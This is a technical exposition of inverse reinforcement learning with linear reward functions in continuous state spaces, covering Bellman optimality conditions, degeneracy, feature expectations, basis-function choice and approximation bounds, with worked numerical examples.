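# Inverse reinforcement learning with linear reward functions in continuous state spaces

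## The inverse problem and why a continuum of states makes it harder

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a numerical score, and ordinary reinforcement learning takes that function as given and computes a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is useful when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to score. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging onto a highway. The driver has to avoid a crash and keep up an adequate speed, among many other things, and no obvious formula trades these off the way a good driver does. Sometimes the reward itself is of interest, as when a biologist wants to know what goals an animal is pursuing.

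### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts. In the driving example, a state s describes the position and speed of the driver's car and of the cars nearby. An action a is a choice such as braking or holding speed. Transition probabilities P_a(s′|s) give the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. The reward R(s) scores each state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now.

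"Markov" refers to a restriction on the transitions. Bagnell and Boots explain in *MDP notes* that once the most recent state and the actions are fixed, the earlier history does not affect what happens next. The state therefore has to contain everything relevant, which for a car includes its speed as well as its position.

A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a driver who starts in s and follows π from then on. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum for a driver who takes action a once, whatever π recommends, and then goes back to π:

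Q^π(s,a) = R(s) + γ · (expected value of V^π at the next state).

The inverse method relies on Bellman optimality, which says that a policy π is optimal exactly when its action has the highest action value in every state. This condition only checks single departures from π, but that is enough to rule out gains from several. Suppose a driver departs from π several times. If no single departure increases the value, the last one can be replaced with π's action without lowering the value, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. If the departures never end, discounting makes those far enough in the future too small to matter.

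### The problem turned round

In the inverse problem, everything in the MDP is known except the reward R. For now, the researcher also knows the expert's policy in every state, not just the states the expert visited. The task is to find a reward under which that policy is optimal.

Control theorists studied the inverse problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law as given and looked for all the performance indices (total costs) that make it optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control, a linear control law and quadratic losses with constant coefficients. The states of such a system already form a continuum, but the problem is manageable because the quadratic form leaves only finitely many coefficients to find.

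Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem for learning agents. In the definition that Wikipedia's *Apprenticeship learning* takes from him, the task is to use measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, together with a model of its physical environment, to find "the reward function that the agent is optimizing". Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so Kalman's earlier question, which asked for all the indices, turned out to be better.

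According to Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then moved the problem into MDPs in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell gave one algorithm for a finite table of rewards, another for rewards that are weighted sums of known functions on a large or infinite state space, and a third for an expert known only through sample trajectories. The finite table comes first here because its exact answer can be written on one line.

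### The finite case

Suppose there are n states. The reward is then a list of n numbers, the vector R, and each action a has an n × n matrix P_a whose row for state s holds the probabilities of moving from s to each of the n states. Relabel the actions, state by state, so that the expert's choice always carries the name a1. Ng and Russell's theorem, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out in an introductory account, is that the expert is optimal if and only if

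(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality has to hold in each of the n entries.

The proof takes a few lines, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lays out the main steps. Bellman optimality requires Q(s,a1) ≥ Q(s,a). Both sides contain R(s), which depends on the state alone, so it cancels, and what remains is a comparison of the next states: P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. The expert's value V satisfies V = R + γP_a1 V, because the expert collects the reward of the present state and then the discounted value of wherever a1 leads. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R, and substituting that into the comparison gives the theorem. (If the reward could depend on the action as well, R would not cancel and the condition would carry an extra term.)

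The formula is easiest to read from right to left. R gives the reward in each state. The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and its entry for a pair (s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits the expert makes to s′ when starting from s. Multiplying R by this matrix therefore gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. Multiplying by P_a1 − P_a then gives the difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and the alternative. So the theorem's condition is that replacing the expert's action with another for one step never raises the expected value of what follows.

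A toy road shows it at work. Let there be two states, lane and shoulder, and two actions: a1 puts the car in the lane for certain, and a2 puts it on the shoulder for certain. The expert always takes a1, and γ = 0.9. The inverse matrix has rows (10, 0) and (9, 1). A car that starts in the lane pays it ten discounted visits and the shoulder none; a car that starts on the shoulder pays that one visit and the lane nine. Both rows of P_a1 − P_a2 are (1, −1). Multiplying out, both rows of the condition become

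R(lane) − R(shoulder) ≥ 0.

An expert who always steers into the lane is optimal if and only if the lane is worth at least as much as the shoulder. This condition is correct but very weak, because many reward functions satisfy it.

### Degeneracy

The rewards (1, 0), (100, 99), (−3, −40) and (0, 0) all pass the test. Under the last, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's and its exact opposite. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal, and treats it as a key issue in all three of the paper's algorithms.

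Degeneracy would remain even with unlimited data. In the toy road, the policy and the transitions are both known perfectly, yet half the plane of possible rewards is consistent with them. Doubling a solution gives another solution, and so does adding the same constant to every state's reward. Dexter and colleagues require strict optimality, replacing ≥ with >, which rules out the zero reward but keeps nearly all of the half-plane.

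The inverse problem can also have solutions that are all uninformative. Suppose an expert on the same road always stays where it is, whether in the lane or on the shoulder. Staying in the lane is optimal only if the lane is worth at least as much as the shoulder, and staying on the shoulder is optimal only if the reverse is true. The two rewards must therefore be equal, which makes every policy optimal, so the solutions don't distinguish the expert's behavior from any other. The driver may simply dislike changing position, but a reward that depends only on the state can't express that.

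A related problem appeared early in control theory. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback (a control that depends only on the current state) is optimal for some quadratic index, provided that the index may include a product of state and control. When the family of objectives is broad enough, then, all behaviour in the class is optimal for some objective, and an observer learns nothing about a particular behaviour from the fact that it is optimal for one. A usable method has to restrict the rewards it considers, and then add a preference or normalisation that selects one reward from those that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing rewards that separate the expert's policy from other policies as widely as possible.

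### What changes on a continuum

Position and speed vary continuously, so their values can't be listed as n states. Dexter and colleagues let the state take any value from −1 to 1 but keep the set of actions finite. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024), Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues let actions vary continuously as well. They also minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips signs. The theory is young. Two decades after Ng and Russell, Dexter and colleagues presented their algorithm as, to their knowledge, the first for continuous states with guarantees of correctness. Kamoutsi and colleagues still describe the problem over uncountable spaces as "largely unexplored".

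Dividing the continuum into cells so that the finite theorem applies works on a single interval, but quickly becomes impractical for a problem like driving. Four variables (position and speed, for one's own car and one neighbour) at 50 cells each make 6.25 million states, and each action's transition matrix then has about 39 trillion entries. Finer cells also require more data. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) analysed the finite problem with transitions estimated from samples and found that their method needs on the order of n² log(nm) samples for n states and m actions. Halving the cell width in four dimensions multiplies n by 16 and that figure by more than 256.

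Without the grid, each part of the finite condition has to change.

In a continuous state space, the reward is a function on an uncountable set, so it can no longer be written as a finite list with one value per state. No finite collection of numbers determines an arbitrary function of this kind.

The matrices become operators, that is, rules that turn one function into another. Applied to a function u, the operator P_a returns the expected value of u one step later:

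(P_a u)(s) = ∫ u(s′) P_a(s′|s) ds′,

where P_a(s′|s) is now a probability density. The expert's value solves the equation V = R + γP_a1 V as before, but this is now an equation between functions, and there is no table to hand to a matrix-inversion routine. The series survives, though. P_a1 takes averages, and an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so for a bounded reward the term γ^t P_a1^t R is never larger than γ^t times the largest absolute reward. The sum converges, and V exists and is unique.

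The condition (P_a1 V)(s) ≥ (P_a V)(s) must hold for every alternative action a at every state s, so a continuous state space produces infinitely many inequalities.

A continuum of states also creates a smaller problem with relabelling the expert's action as a1. Relabelling is harmless in a finite table, but on a continuum it can combine different transition laws under one action, with a jump wherever the expert switches from, say, holding speed to braking. Dexter and colleagues assume a constant expert action, and their main worked case requires transition densities with suitably bounded derivatives. An expert who changes actions across the state space may not fit that case after relabelling, even if the transitions of each original action are smooth.

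### Two separate difficulties

The operator is mostly a computational problem, because V is well defined for any one reward and simulation or numerical integration will approximate it. The unknowns and the constraints are harder, and they are best treated separately because solving one problem does not help with the other.

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of k known functions of the state, R = w_1φ_1 + … + w_kφ_k. The unknown is now a finite list again, the k weights, but the expert must still be optimal at every one of infinitely many states. With k = 2, each pair of a state and an alternative action typically restricts the weights to a half-plane whose edge passes through the origin, and the solutions are the weight pairs that lie in all of these half-planes. Their intersection may be a simple wedge, but finding its two edges requires searching the continuum of states for the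 most restrictive constraints.

Testing the inequality at a thousand chosen states makes the number of constraints finite. But if R can be any function, it still has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so the thousand constraints leave it almost entirely undetermined.

A practical method therefore has to restrict the functions it searches over to a finite-dimensional family and replace the uncountably many constraints with a finite subset. In his lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) notes that with continuous states one "can't write down all constraints", and lists sampled constraints and a linear reward among the remedies. Kamoutsi and colleagues call the restriction to a finite-dimensional family a tightening of the problem and the use of finitely many constraints a relaxation.

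Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen functions can only remove solutions, while checking the constraints at a finite set of states can only add them. If the expert's true reward is not such a sum, it is excluded, and in a bad case only w = 0 is left. A reward that passes at every tested state may still fail somewhere in between. These errors can hide each other. If the functions are too limited to express any informative reward for the expert, a check at every state would reject all weight vectors except the degenerate ones, and the researcher would see that something was wrong. A check at too few states may let a non-zero vector through, and the result then looks like a success.

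## Why the value of a fixed policy is linear in the weights

From here on, the reward is the weighted sum introduced above:

R(s) = w_1φ_1(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

The k known functions φ_i are the basis functions, which many papers call features. For highway driving, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) suggests one function for whether the car has just hit another car and a second for whether it is in the middle lane. The weights describe how the driver trades off considerations like these.

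The value of a fixed policy has the same form as the reward. Define the basis value V_i^π(s) as the expected discounted sum of φ_i for a driver who starts in s and follows π, as if φ_i were the whole reward. Then

V^π(s) = w_1V_1^π(s) + … + w_kV_k^π(s).

The basis values depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the weights, so a researcher can compute them before knowing the reward.

### The derivation

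Let s_0 = s, s_1, s_2, … be the states along a random path under π. The derivation has five lines, where t runs over time steps and i over basis functions:

1. V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t) ]
2. = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_iφ_i(s_t) ]
3. = E[ Σ_i w_i Σ_t γ^t φ_i(s_t) ]
4. = Σ_i w_i E[ Σ_t γ^t φ_i(s_t) ]
5. = Σ_i w_i V_i^π(s)

Line 1 is the definition of value, and line 2 substitutes the weighted sum for the reward. Line 3 regroups the terms along a single path, which is valid because each of the k series converges. If φ_i never exceeds B in absolute value, neither does its discounted sum exceed B/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Line 4 uses linearity of expectation: the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values. This holds without independence, so it applies even though all k sums come from the same path and usually depend heavily on each other. Line 5 applies the definition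 of a basis value.

The infinite sum over time stays inside the expectation throughout. To compute a basis value, we often move the sum outside and write V_i^π(s) = Σ_t γ^t E[φ_i(s_t)], but this exchange needs its own justification. If we truncate the sum after H steps, the two versions are equal because expectation is linear over finite sums. In either version, the omitted terms add up to at most Bγ^H/(1 − γ) in absolute value. This bound goes to zero as H grows, so the infinite versions are equal too.

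That argument needs both bounded basis functions and γ below 1. For example, suppose φ(s) = s, which is unbounded, and γ = 1/2. If the state starts at 1 and doubles at every step, every discounted term equals 1 and the sum diverges. This can't happen if the states lie in a closed interval and the basis function is continuous, because the function is then bounded.

Abbeel and Ng give essentially this derivation for an MDP with finitely many states. The derivation does not depend on the number of states, so it also holds in a continuous state space, where the expectations become integrals. It also does not require π to be optimal, so the formula gives the correct value of the expert's policy even under weights for which that policy is a poor choice.

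### Feature expectations and the occupancy measure

If the starting state is random, averaging each basis value over the starting states gives a vector of k numbers, μ(π), called the policy's feature expectations. The policy's average value is the inner product w·μ(π).

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same average value under every weight vector, even if they choose different actions. Abbeel and Ng point out that if two vectors of feature expectations lie within ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, the two values differ by at most ε. They also use linearity to mix policies. Flipping a fair coin once at the start, then following either π_1 or π_2 from then on, gives feature expectations halfway between those of the two policies.

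Averaging over starting states loses information. A policy can do well on average and still act badly in a state that few paths reach. So μ(π) is enough to compare whole policies from the same starting distribution, but checking that the expert is optimal in every state requires the basis values as functions of s.

Research on transfer between tasks uses the same quantities under the name successor features. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the i-th successor feature is the expected discounted sum of φ_i after a given state and action. An agent that has learned these for one policy can evaluate that policy on any new task whose reward uses the same basis functions. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) evaluates one policy under a list of weight vectors this way, taking an inner product for each.

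There is also a version that doesn't mention a basis at all. The occupancy measure ρ^π of a policy assigns to each region of states and actions the expected discounted number of visits:

ρ^π(E) = Σ_t γ^t · (probability that the state and action at time t lie in E).

Its total mass is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Kamoutsi and colleagues write the value of a policy as the integral of the cost against this measure. With rewards in place of costs,

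average value of π = ∫ R dρ^π = Σ_i w_i ∫ φ_i dρ^π,

so each feature expectation is the integral of one basis function. In the finite case, the inverse matrix (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ contained the same discounted visit counts, one row for each starting state.

Discounting guarantees that the measure is finite. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies large populations of interacting agents and scores each policy by its long-run average reward, without discounting. Feature expectations are again sums of features weighted by visit frequencies, but the paper has to assume that every policy settles into stable long-run behaviour, because otherwise the averages might have no limit.

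### The interval example

A small numerical example illustrates all of this, and later sections will use it again. The states are the points from 0 to 1. The action "right" moves s to (s + 1)/2, halfway to 1, and "left" moves s to s/2, halfway to 0. The discount factor is 1/2, the expert always goes right, and there are two basis functions, φ_1(s) = s and φ_2(s) = s².

Each step to the right halves the distance to 1. After t steps the expert is therefore at

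s_t = 1 − (1 − s)/2^t.

For the first basis value, multiply by (1/2)^t and add up:

V_1(s) = Σ_t (1/2)^t − (1 − s) Σ_t (1/4)^t = 2 − (4/3)(1 − s) = 2/3 + 4s/3.

For the second, square s_t before adding. The square is 1 − 2(1 − s)/2^t + (1 − s)²/4^t, and after discounting the three terms form geometric series with ratios 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

V_2(s) = 2 − (8/3)(1 − s) + (8/7)(1 − s)².

These two formulas are enough to evaluate the expert under every reward of the form w_1s + w_2s². For example, w = (1, 1) rewards being far to the right, and w = (1, −1) gives the reward s − s², which favours the middle.

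| Start s | V_1(s) | V_2(s) | Value for w = (1, 1) | Value for w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 10/21 | 8/7 | 4/21 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 20/21 | 16/7 | 8/21 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The last two columns come from adding and subtracting the two before them, with no new simulation. A direct calculation confirms the entry for starting from 0 under the reward s − s². The discounted reward at step t is (1/4)^t − (1/8)^t, and these terms sum to 4/3 − 8/7 = 4/21.

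The expert is not optimal for w = (1, −1). At s = 1 it stays there and receives zero reward at every step, although one step left would take it to the best state on the interval. The table still gives the correct value of the expert's policy.

If every starting state is equally likely, averaging the two formulas over the interval gives the feature expectations μ = (4/3, 22/21). The average value is then 50/21 for the first weight vector and 2/7 for the second. When the starting state is 0, the occupancy measure puts mass 1 on the state 0, mass 1/2 on the state 1/2, mass 1/4 on the state 3/4, and so on, for a total of 2.

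### Where linearity stops

The identity needs the policy to stay the same while the weights change. The optimal value doesn't satisfy this condition, because a new reward may call for a new policy. *State2vec* (2019) describes this as a "double dependency" on w, which defines both the task and the policy. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, write the optimal value as a maximum over policies:

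V*(w) = max over π of w·μ(π).

Each policy's value is a linear function of w, and the optimal value at each w is the largest of these values. A maximum of linear functions is always convex. At the weight vector halfway between w and w′, any policy's value is the average of its values at w and w′, and neither of those can exceed the optimal value at the same weights. So the optimal value at the halfway point is at most the average of the optimal values at w and w′.

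The interval example shows that the optimal value need not be linear in the weights. With only the first basis function, the reward is w_1s. If w_1 is positive, the best policy is to go right forever, and the optimal value is w_1(2/3 + 4s/3). If w_1 is negative, the best policy is to go left forever. The state then shrinks as s/2^t, the basis value is 4s/3, and the optimal value is 4w_1s/3. Starting from s = 1/2, the optimal value as a function of w_1 has slope 2/3 when w_1 is negative and 4/3 when it is positive, so it is not linear.

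The optimal policy changes more abruptly than the value. Moving w_1 from −0.01 to 0.01 barely affects the optimal value but reverses the best action in every state. This switch happens at the zero reward, but others can happen elsewhere. On the toy road with a lane and a shoulder, steering into the lane is optimal when the lane's reward is 1 and the shoulder's is 0.99. If the shoulder's reward rises to 1.01, steering onto the shoulder becomes optimal. Near such a point, a small error in the weights produces completely different behaviour.

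The value of a fixed policy is easy to confuse with the optimal value. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider a true cost that is a weighted average of known costs c_i, and state that "by linearity" the optimal value function is a weighted average of functions u_i. Their symbol for u_i includes both the star that marks an optimal value and the name of the expert's policy. The statement is correct if u_i is the cost of the expert's policy under c_i, but false if u_i is the lowest achievable cost under c_i. For example, the costs s and −s, with equal weights, average to a cost of zero, for which the optimal value is 0. But the lowest achievable costs are 4s/3 under s (always left) and −2/3 − 4s/3 under −s (always right), and these average to −1/3.

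For the inverse problem this limit matters less than it might seem, because the expert's policy is given and doesn't change with w. Bellman optimality only tests single departures from that policy. The action value of a departure is

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_i w_i ( φ_i(s) + γ · expected value of V_i^π at the next state ),

which is linear in w as well. The whole test of optimality therefore consists of linear inequalities in the weights, and at no point does it require the optimal value for some other w.

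The limit does matter for methods that propose a weight vector, compute the best policy for it, and compare that policy with the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works this way, so each new proposal requires solving a new control problem. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider this a significant computational burden, particularly in continuous state spaces, where solving even one such problem takes a lot of computation. Alegre and colleagues reduce the repeated work by building a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every w. Building the set requires solving a series of control problems, but the optimal value for new weights is then the largest of the inner products over the set.

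### Computing the basis values

Each basis value satisfies the usual equation for the value of a policy, with φ_i in place of the reward:

V_i^π(s) = φ_i(s) + γ · (expected value of V_i^π at the next state).

Any method of policy evaluation therefore works, applied k times.

Sometimes the equation has an exact solution. In the interval example, going right turns a polynomial in s into another polynomial of the same degree, so one can guess the form of the answer and match coefficients. Try V_1(s) = a + bs. The equation becomes

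a + bs = s + (1/2)(a + b(s + 1)/2).

The coefficients of s give b = 1 + b/4, so b = 4/3. The constants give a = a/2 + b/4, so a = 2/3. This is the same formula as before, derived without summing an infinite series. Few realistic problems have transitions that make the calculation this easy.

Monte Carlo simulation only requires the ability to run the policy. Each rollout starts in s and follows π, and we record the discounted sum of each basis function along the path. We then average these sums over many rollouts. All k basis functions can be evaluated on the same rollouts, so adding a twenty-first only requires evaluating it on the stored paths.

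Each rollout must stop after a finite number of steps, H. If the basis functions are at most 1 in absolute value, stopping there changes each basis value by at most γ^H/(1 − γ), the sum of the discounts left out. Abbeel and Ng therefore choose H to be at least log_γ(ε(1 − γ)), which keeps the error within ε. For ε = 0.01, this requires 8 steps when γ = 0.5, 66 when γ = 0.9, and 917 when γ = 0.99.

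Random transitions add sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. With γ = 0.9 and basis functions between 0 and 1, a discounted sum lies between 0 and 10, so its standard deviation is at most 5. In that worst case, bringing the standard error down to 0.05 takes 10,000 rollouts. (The interval example has no randomness, and a single rollout is enough.)

Since the value is linear in the weights, an error of at most δ in each estimated basis value causes an error of at most δ(|w_1| + … + |w_k|) in the estimated value of the policy. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1, this error is at most δ, and the same basis estimates work for all such weight vectors. A researcher can therefore choose how accurately to estimate the basis values before searching for the weights.

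In a continuous state space, Monte Carlo rollouts from s give the basis values only at s. Testing the expert at a thousand states requires basis values at all the states that each action might lead to, and each of these needs its own rollouts. Temporal-difference methods avoid these repeated rollouts by fitting a function over the whole state space to recorded transitions. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) derives such methods for feature expectations from the equation at the start of this subsection, which has the same form as the equation for an action value.

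Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD) is a standard method of this type. It approximates each basis value by a weighted sum of a second set of functions, ψ_1 to ψ_p, which need not be the functions that make up the reward. For a recorded transition from s to s′, the temporal difference is

φ_i(s) + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s).

For the true basis value, these differences average to zero over the transitions that leave any given state. LSTD sets the coefficients so that, for each j, the sum over the data of the differences multiplied by ψ_j(s) is zero. This gives p linear equations in p unknowns. Only the right-hand side changes between the k basis functions, so the matrix needs to be built and factored only once.

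In the interval example, if ψ consists of 1, s and s², LSTD can reproduce V_1 and V_2 exactly from three recorded moves to the right, each from a different state. With only 1 and s, it still reproduces V_1, which is a straight line, but it can only fit a line to V_2, which is curved, and more data won't remove the resulting error.

In *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011) adapted LSTD to feature expectations and called the result LSTD-μ. They did this because Monte Carlo estimation requires complete trajectories from the expert and a simulator for every other policy the algorithm tries. LSTD-μ works from a fixed batch of transitions, including those generated by a different policy. This makes it well suited to problems where nobody can run new experiments, though the batch still has to cover the states that matter.

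### Compared with a search over all functions

Most obviously, a basis reduces the unknown from a whole function to k numbers. Once the k basis values are computed, they can be reused for every candidate w. With 20 basis functions, evaluating the expert at a given state under a new reward takes 20 multiplications.

Part of that saving doesn't depend on the basis. If the researcher has stored 1,000 rollouts of 66 steps each, any new reward function, however complicated, can be evaluated on those 66,000 states without further simulation, because the policy hasn't changed and so the paths are still valid. The basis lets the researcher store k averages instead of the paths.

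A weighted sum of basis functions also makes the set of solutions convex, meaning that any average of two solutions is a solution. This is an advantage over some alternatives, such as a neural network. A neural network also has a finite number of unknowns, and the value is still linear in the reward, but the reward is not linear in the parameters, so the set of solutions may not be convex. Suppose the reward in the interval example is θ_1θ_2s, a network with two multipliers in a row. The expert is optimal exactly when the product θ_1θ_2 is at least zero. The parameters (3, 1) and (−1, −3) both satisfy this condition, but their midpoint (1, −1) does not.

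The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward even without a basis, because integration against the occupancy measure is linear. For any two reward functions R and R′, the value under R + R′ is the value under R plus the value under R′. If the expert is optimal for both rewards, it is therefore optimal for their sum and for any positive multiple of either. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for all bounded cost functions with bounded slope. Those that make the expert optimal form a convex cone, and finding one is a linear feasibility problem with infinitely many unknowns. Using a basis makes the problem finite-dimensional but excludes every reward outside the basis's span.

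Alkır and colleagues treat both kinds of reward, which shows what extra work the additional dimensions require. For weighted sums of finitely many features, they obtain a convex problem in finitely many multipliers and solve it by gradient descent with a constant step size. For rewards from an infinite-dimensional function space, they also find a gradient method with guarantees, but they have to define derivatives with respect to functions and prove separately that these derivatives are well behaved. Their model has finitely many states and no discounting, so the comparison applies here only by analogy.

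Kamoutsi and colleagues make the problem finite by using one basis for the cost function and a second for the value function, and they search for both sets of coefficients together. This avoids computing basis values in advance, but it adds unknowns, and the second basis has to approximate the value function well. Using the identity V^π = Σ_i w_iV_i^π instead gives the value function from the reward weights. This leaves only the k weights as unknowns but requires k policy evaluations before the search begins.

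## Choosing the basis functions

The linear method can only return a linear combination of its basis functions, so some combination of them should be close to the expert's true reward. The basis should also be small, because each function requires one policy evaluation and adds a coefficient to fit in a problem that already has too many solutions.

### Functions that cover the state space

The simplest basis function is an indicator, which equals 1 inside some region and 0 outside it. If the regions split the state space into cells, each weight is the reward of its cell, so the weights are easy to interpret. An abrupt change in reward, such as at the edge of a road, can be represented exactly if the cell boundaries follow it. However, the reward is constant within each cell, so if a whole lane is one cell, no choice of weights can reward a driver for keeping to the middle of it.

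Boundaries can also cause accidental ties. In the interval example, a single indicator for states at or above 1/2 creates a tie between the two actions at s = 1. Going right always lands in that region, and going left lands outside it from every state except s = 1, where it lands exactly on 1/2. Moving the boundary to 0.51 removes the tie.

Gaussian bumps have the form exp(−‖s − c‖²/2σ²), where the centres c lie on a grid and σ sets the width. If σ is a quarter of the grid spacing, setting every weight to 1 gives a reward of about 1 at each centre but only 0.27 halfway between neighbours, and these dips come from the grid rather than the expert's behaviour. If σ is three times the spacing, neighbouring bumps are almost the same function (their normalised inner product is 0.97), so the data can barely distinguish their weights. A width close to the spacing avoids both problems.

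Polynomials made the interval example easy to solve exactly, but in general they have two weaknesses. First, high powers are very similar to each other. On the interval from 0 to 1, the normalised inner product of s⁹ and s¹⁰ is 0.999, so small errors in the basis values can produce huge weights of opposite sign. Second, each weight changes the reward everywhere, so adjusting the fit in states the expert visits often can produce extreme rewards in states nobody has visited.

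An orthonormal family fixes the first weakness. Its functions satisfy ∫φ_i² ds = 1 and ∫φ_iφ_j ds = 0 for i ≠ j, so none of them duplicates another. Legendre polynomials have this property after rescaling, and they express exactly the same rewards as ordinary powers. Dexter and colleagues also list Chebyshev polynomials and a scaled trigonometric basis. (Chebyshev polynomials are orthogonal only under a weighted integral, so they need an extra factor to meet the definition.)

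Sines and cosines work best for smooth, periodic rewards. If a periodic function has p continuous derivatives, its n-th coefficient shrinks about as fast as 1/n^p, and a few terms are enough. But on the interval from −1 to 1, every function in the standard trigonometric basis has the same value at both ends. The reward R(s) = s is −1 at one end and 1 at the other, so any finite sum of these functions is off by at least 1 at one end or the other.

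### Growth with dimension

The usual way to extend these bases to several dimensions is to multiply one-dimensional functions, one for each axis. With 15 functions per axis, this gives 225 products in two dimensions and 11,390,625 in six. Storing the values of all the six-dimensional products at a thousand states takes about 91 gigabytes, at 8 bytes per value.

Leaving out some products of the per-axis polynomials makes the basis smaller. With fifteen polynomials per axis, the powers run from 0 to 14, and keeping only the products whose powers add up to at most 14 leaves 38,760 basis functions in six dimensions. The smaller basis can no longer express rewards that vary quickly in several variables at once.

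Dexter and colleagues argue that no method is likely to avoid exponential growth in general. If each of d variables can take n values and the transitions are arbitrary, the problem can be equivalent to any inverse problem with n^d states. They therefore assume that the variables fall into blocks that move independently. Solving the inverse problem in each block and adding up the rewards then solves the whole problem. With 15 basis functions per variable, six independent variables would need 90 functions.

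In driving, whether two cars crash depends on the positions of both. A reward that adds a function of one car's state to a function of the other's therefore cannot penalise small gaps between the cars wherever they occur.

### Features made for the task

A researcher who understands the task can choose a few features by hand as basis functions, such as speed, lane and distance to the car ahead. Their number depends on the task, not on the dimension of the state space. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives two further advantages of features over mapping states directly to rewards: they generalise better, and a reward learned in one scenario carries over to others with the same features.

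When features are designed by hand, the designer may leave out one that matters. Without a feature for police cars, for example, no choice of weights can explain why a driver slows down near them. Including every feature that might matter also causes problems, because irrelevant features can correlate with the expert's behaviour by chance.

### The cost of missing the true reward

Let R be the true reward, and let R̂ be its best approximation in the basis, with |R(s) − R̂(s)| ≤ η at every state. Along any path, the discounted sums of R and R̂ differ by at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), so replacing R with R̂ changes any policy's value by at most that amount.

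Write V for values under R and V̂ for values under R̂, and let the expert's policy E be optimal under R. For any other policy π,

V̂^π ≤ V^π + η/(1 − γ) ≤ V^E + η/(1 − γ) ≤ V̂^E + 2η/(1 − γ).

The middle step uses the expert's optimality, and the other two replace one reward with the other. So an expert who is optimal under the true reward is only guaranteed to be within 2η/(1 − γ) of optimal under the best-fitting weights. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, this bound is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is the maximum reward from two steps, which may be more than the value lost by a single wrong action.

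For rewards with jumps, the bound can be useless. Any sum of continuous basis functions has an error of at least 1/2 near a jump from 0 to 1, so the bound is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is the whole range of possible values. Gaussian bumps can still do well on such a reward, because the large errors lie in a narrow strip. Replacing R with R̂ changes a policy's value by the integral of R̂ − R against its occupancy measure, so an error of 1/2 in a strip that takes up 1% of the discounted visits contributes at most 0.005/(1 − γ). But the strip's narrowness only helps if the competing policies also spend little time there, since a policy that stays in the strip incurs the error at every step.

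Even a small misfit can leave the exact constraints with no useful solution. Suppose the true reward in the interval example is s − 0.63s², for which going right is strictly best in every state. Let the basis be the single function φ(s) = s − 0.65s². With a weight of 1, it misses the true reward by at most 0.02. From the formulas for V_1 and V_2, the expert's value at the next state is higher after going right than after going left by

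w(0.357 − 0.371s).

The expert is optimal only if this is never negative. That requires w ≥ 0 at s = 0 and w ≤ 0 at s = 1, so w must be 0. Adding a constant function to the basis would not help, because a constant reward gives all policies the same value. Yet with w = 1, the expert's value is never more than about 0.007 below the best possible, which is within the bound of 0.08. The linear program in the next section therefore allows constraints to be violated at a penalty.

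### When the restriction costs nothing

When the transition densities are weighted sums of an orthonormal family of functions φ_i, that family can serve as the basis even if it approximates the true reward badly. Dexter and colleagues show that replacing any reward R with its projection onto the family, R′ = Σ_i α_iφ_i with α_i = ∫φ_i R ds, does not change which policies are optimal.

To see why, call the leftover part N = R − R′. By construction, ∫Nφ_i ds = 0 for every i. The density of the next state, P_a(s′|s), is a weighted sum of the functions φ_i(s′), so the expected value of N at the next state is also zero. This holds after every action in every state. N therefore contributes N(s) at the starting state, which no policy can change, and averages to zero at every later step:

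V^π under R = V^π under R′ + N(s).

The two rewards rank all policies the same way. Dexter and colleagues' own proof follows fixed sequences of actions. They represent each transition density as an infinite matrix of coefficients and use orthonormality to show that multiplying the matrices gives the density after several steps. The expected reward at any later time then depends on R only through the α_i.

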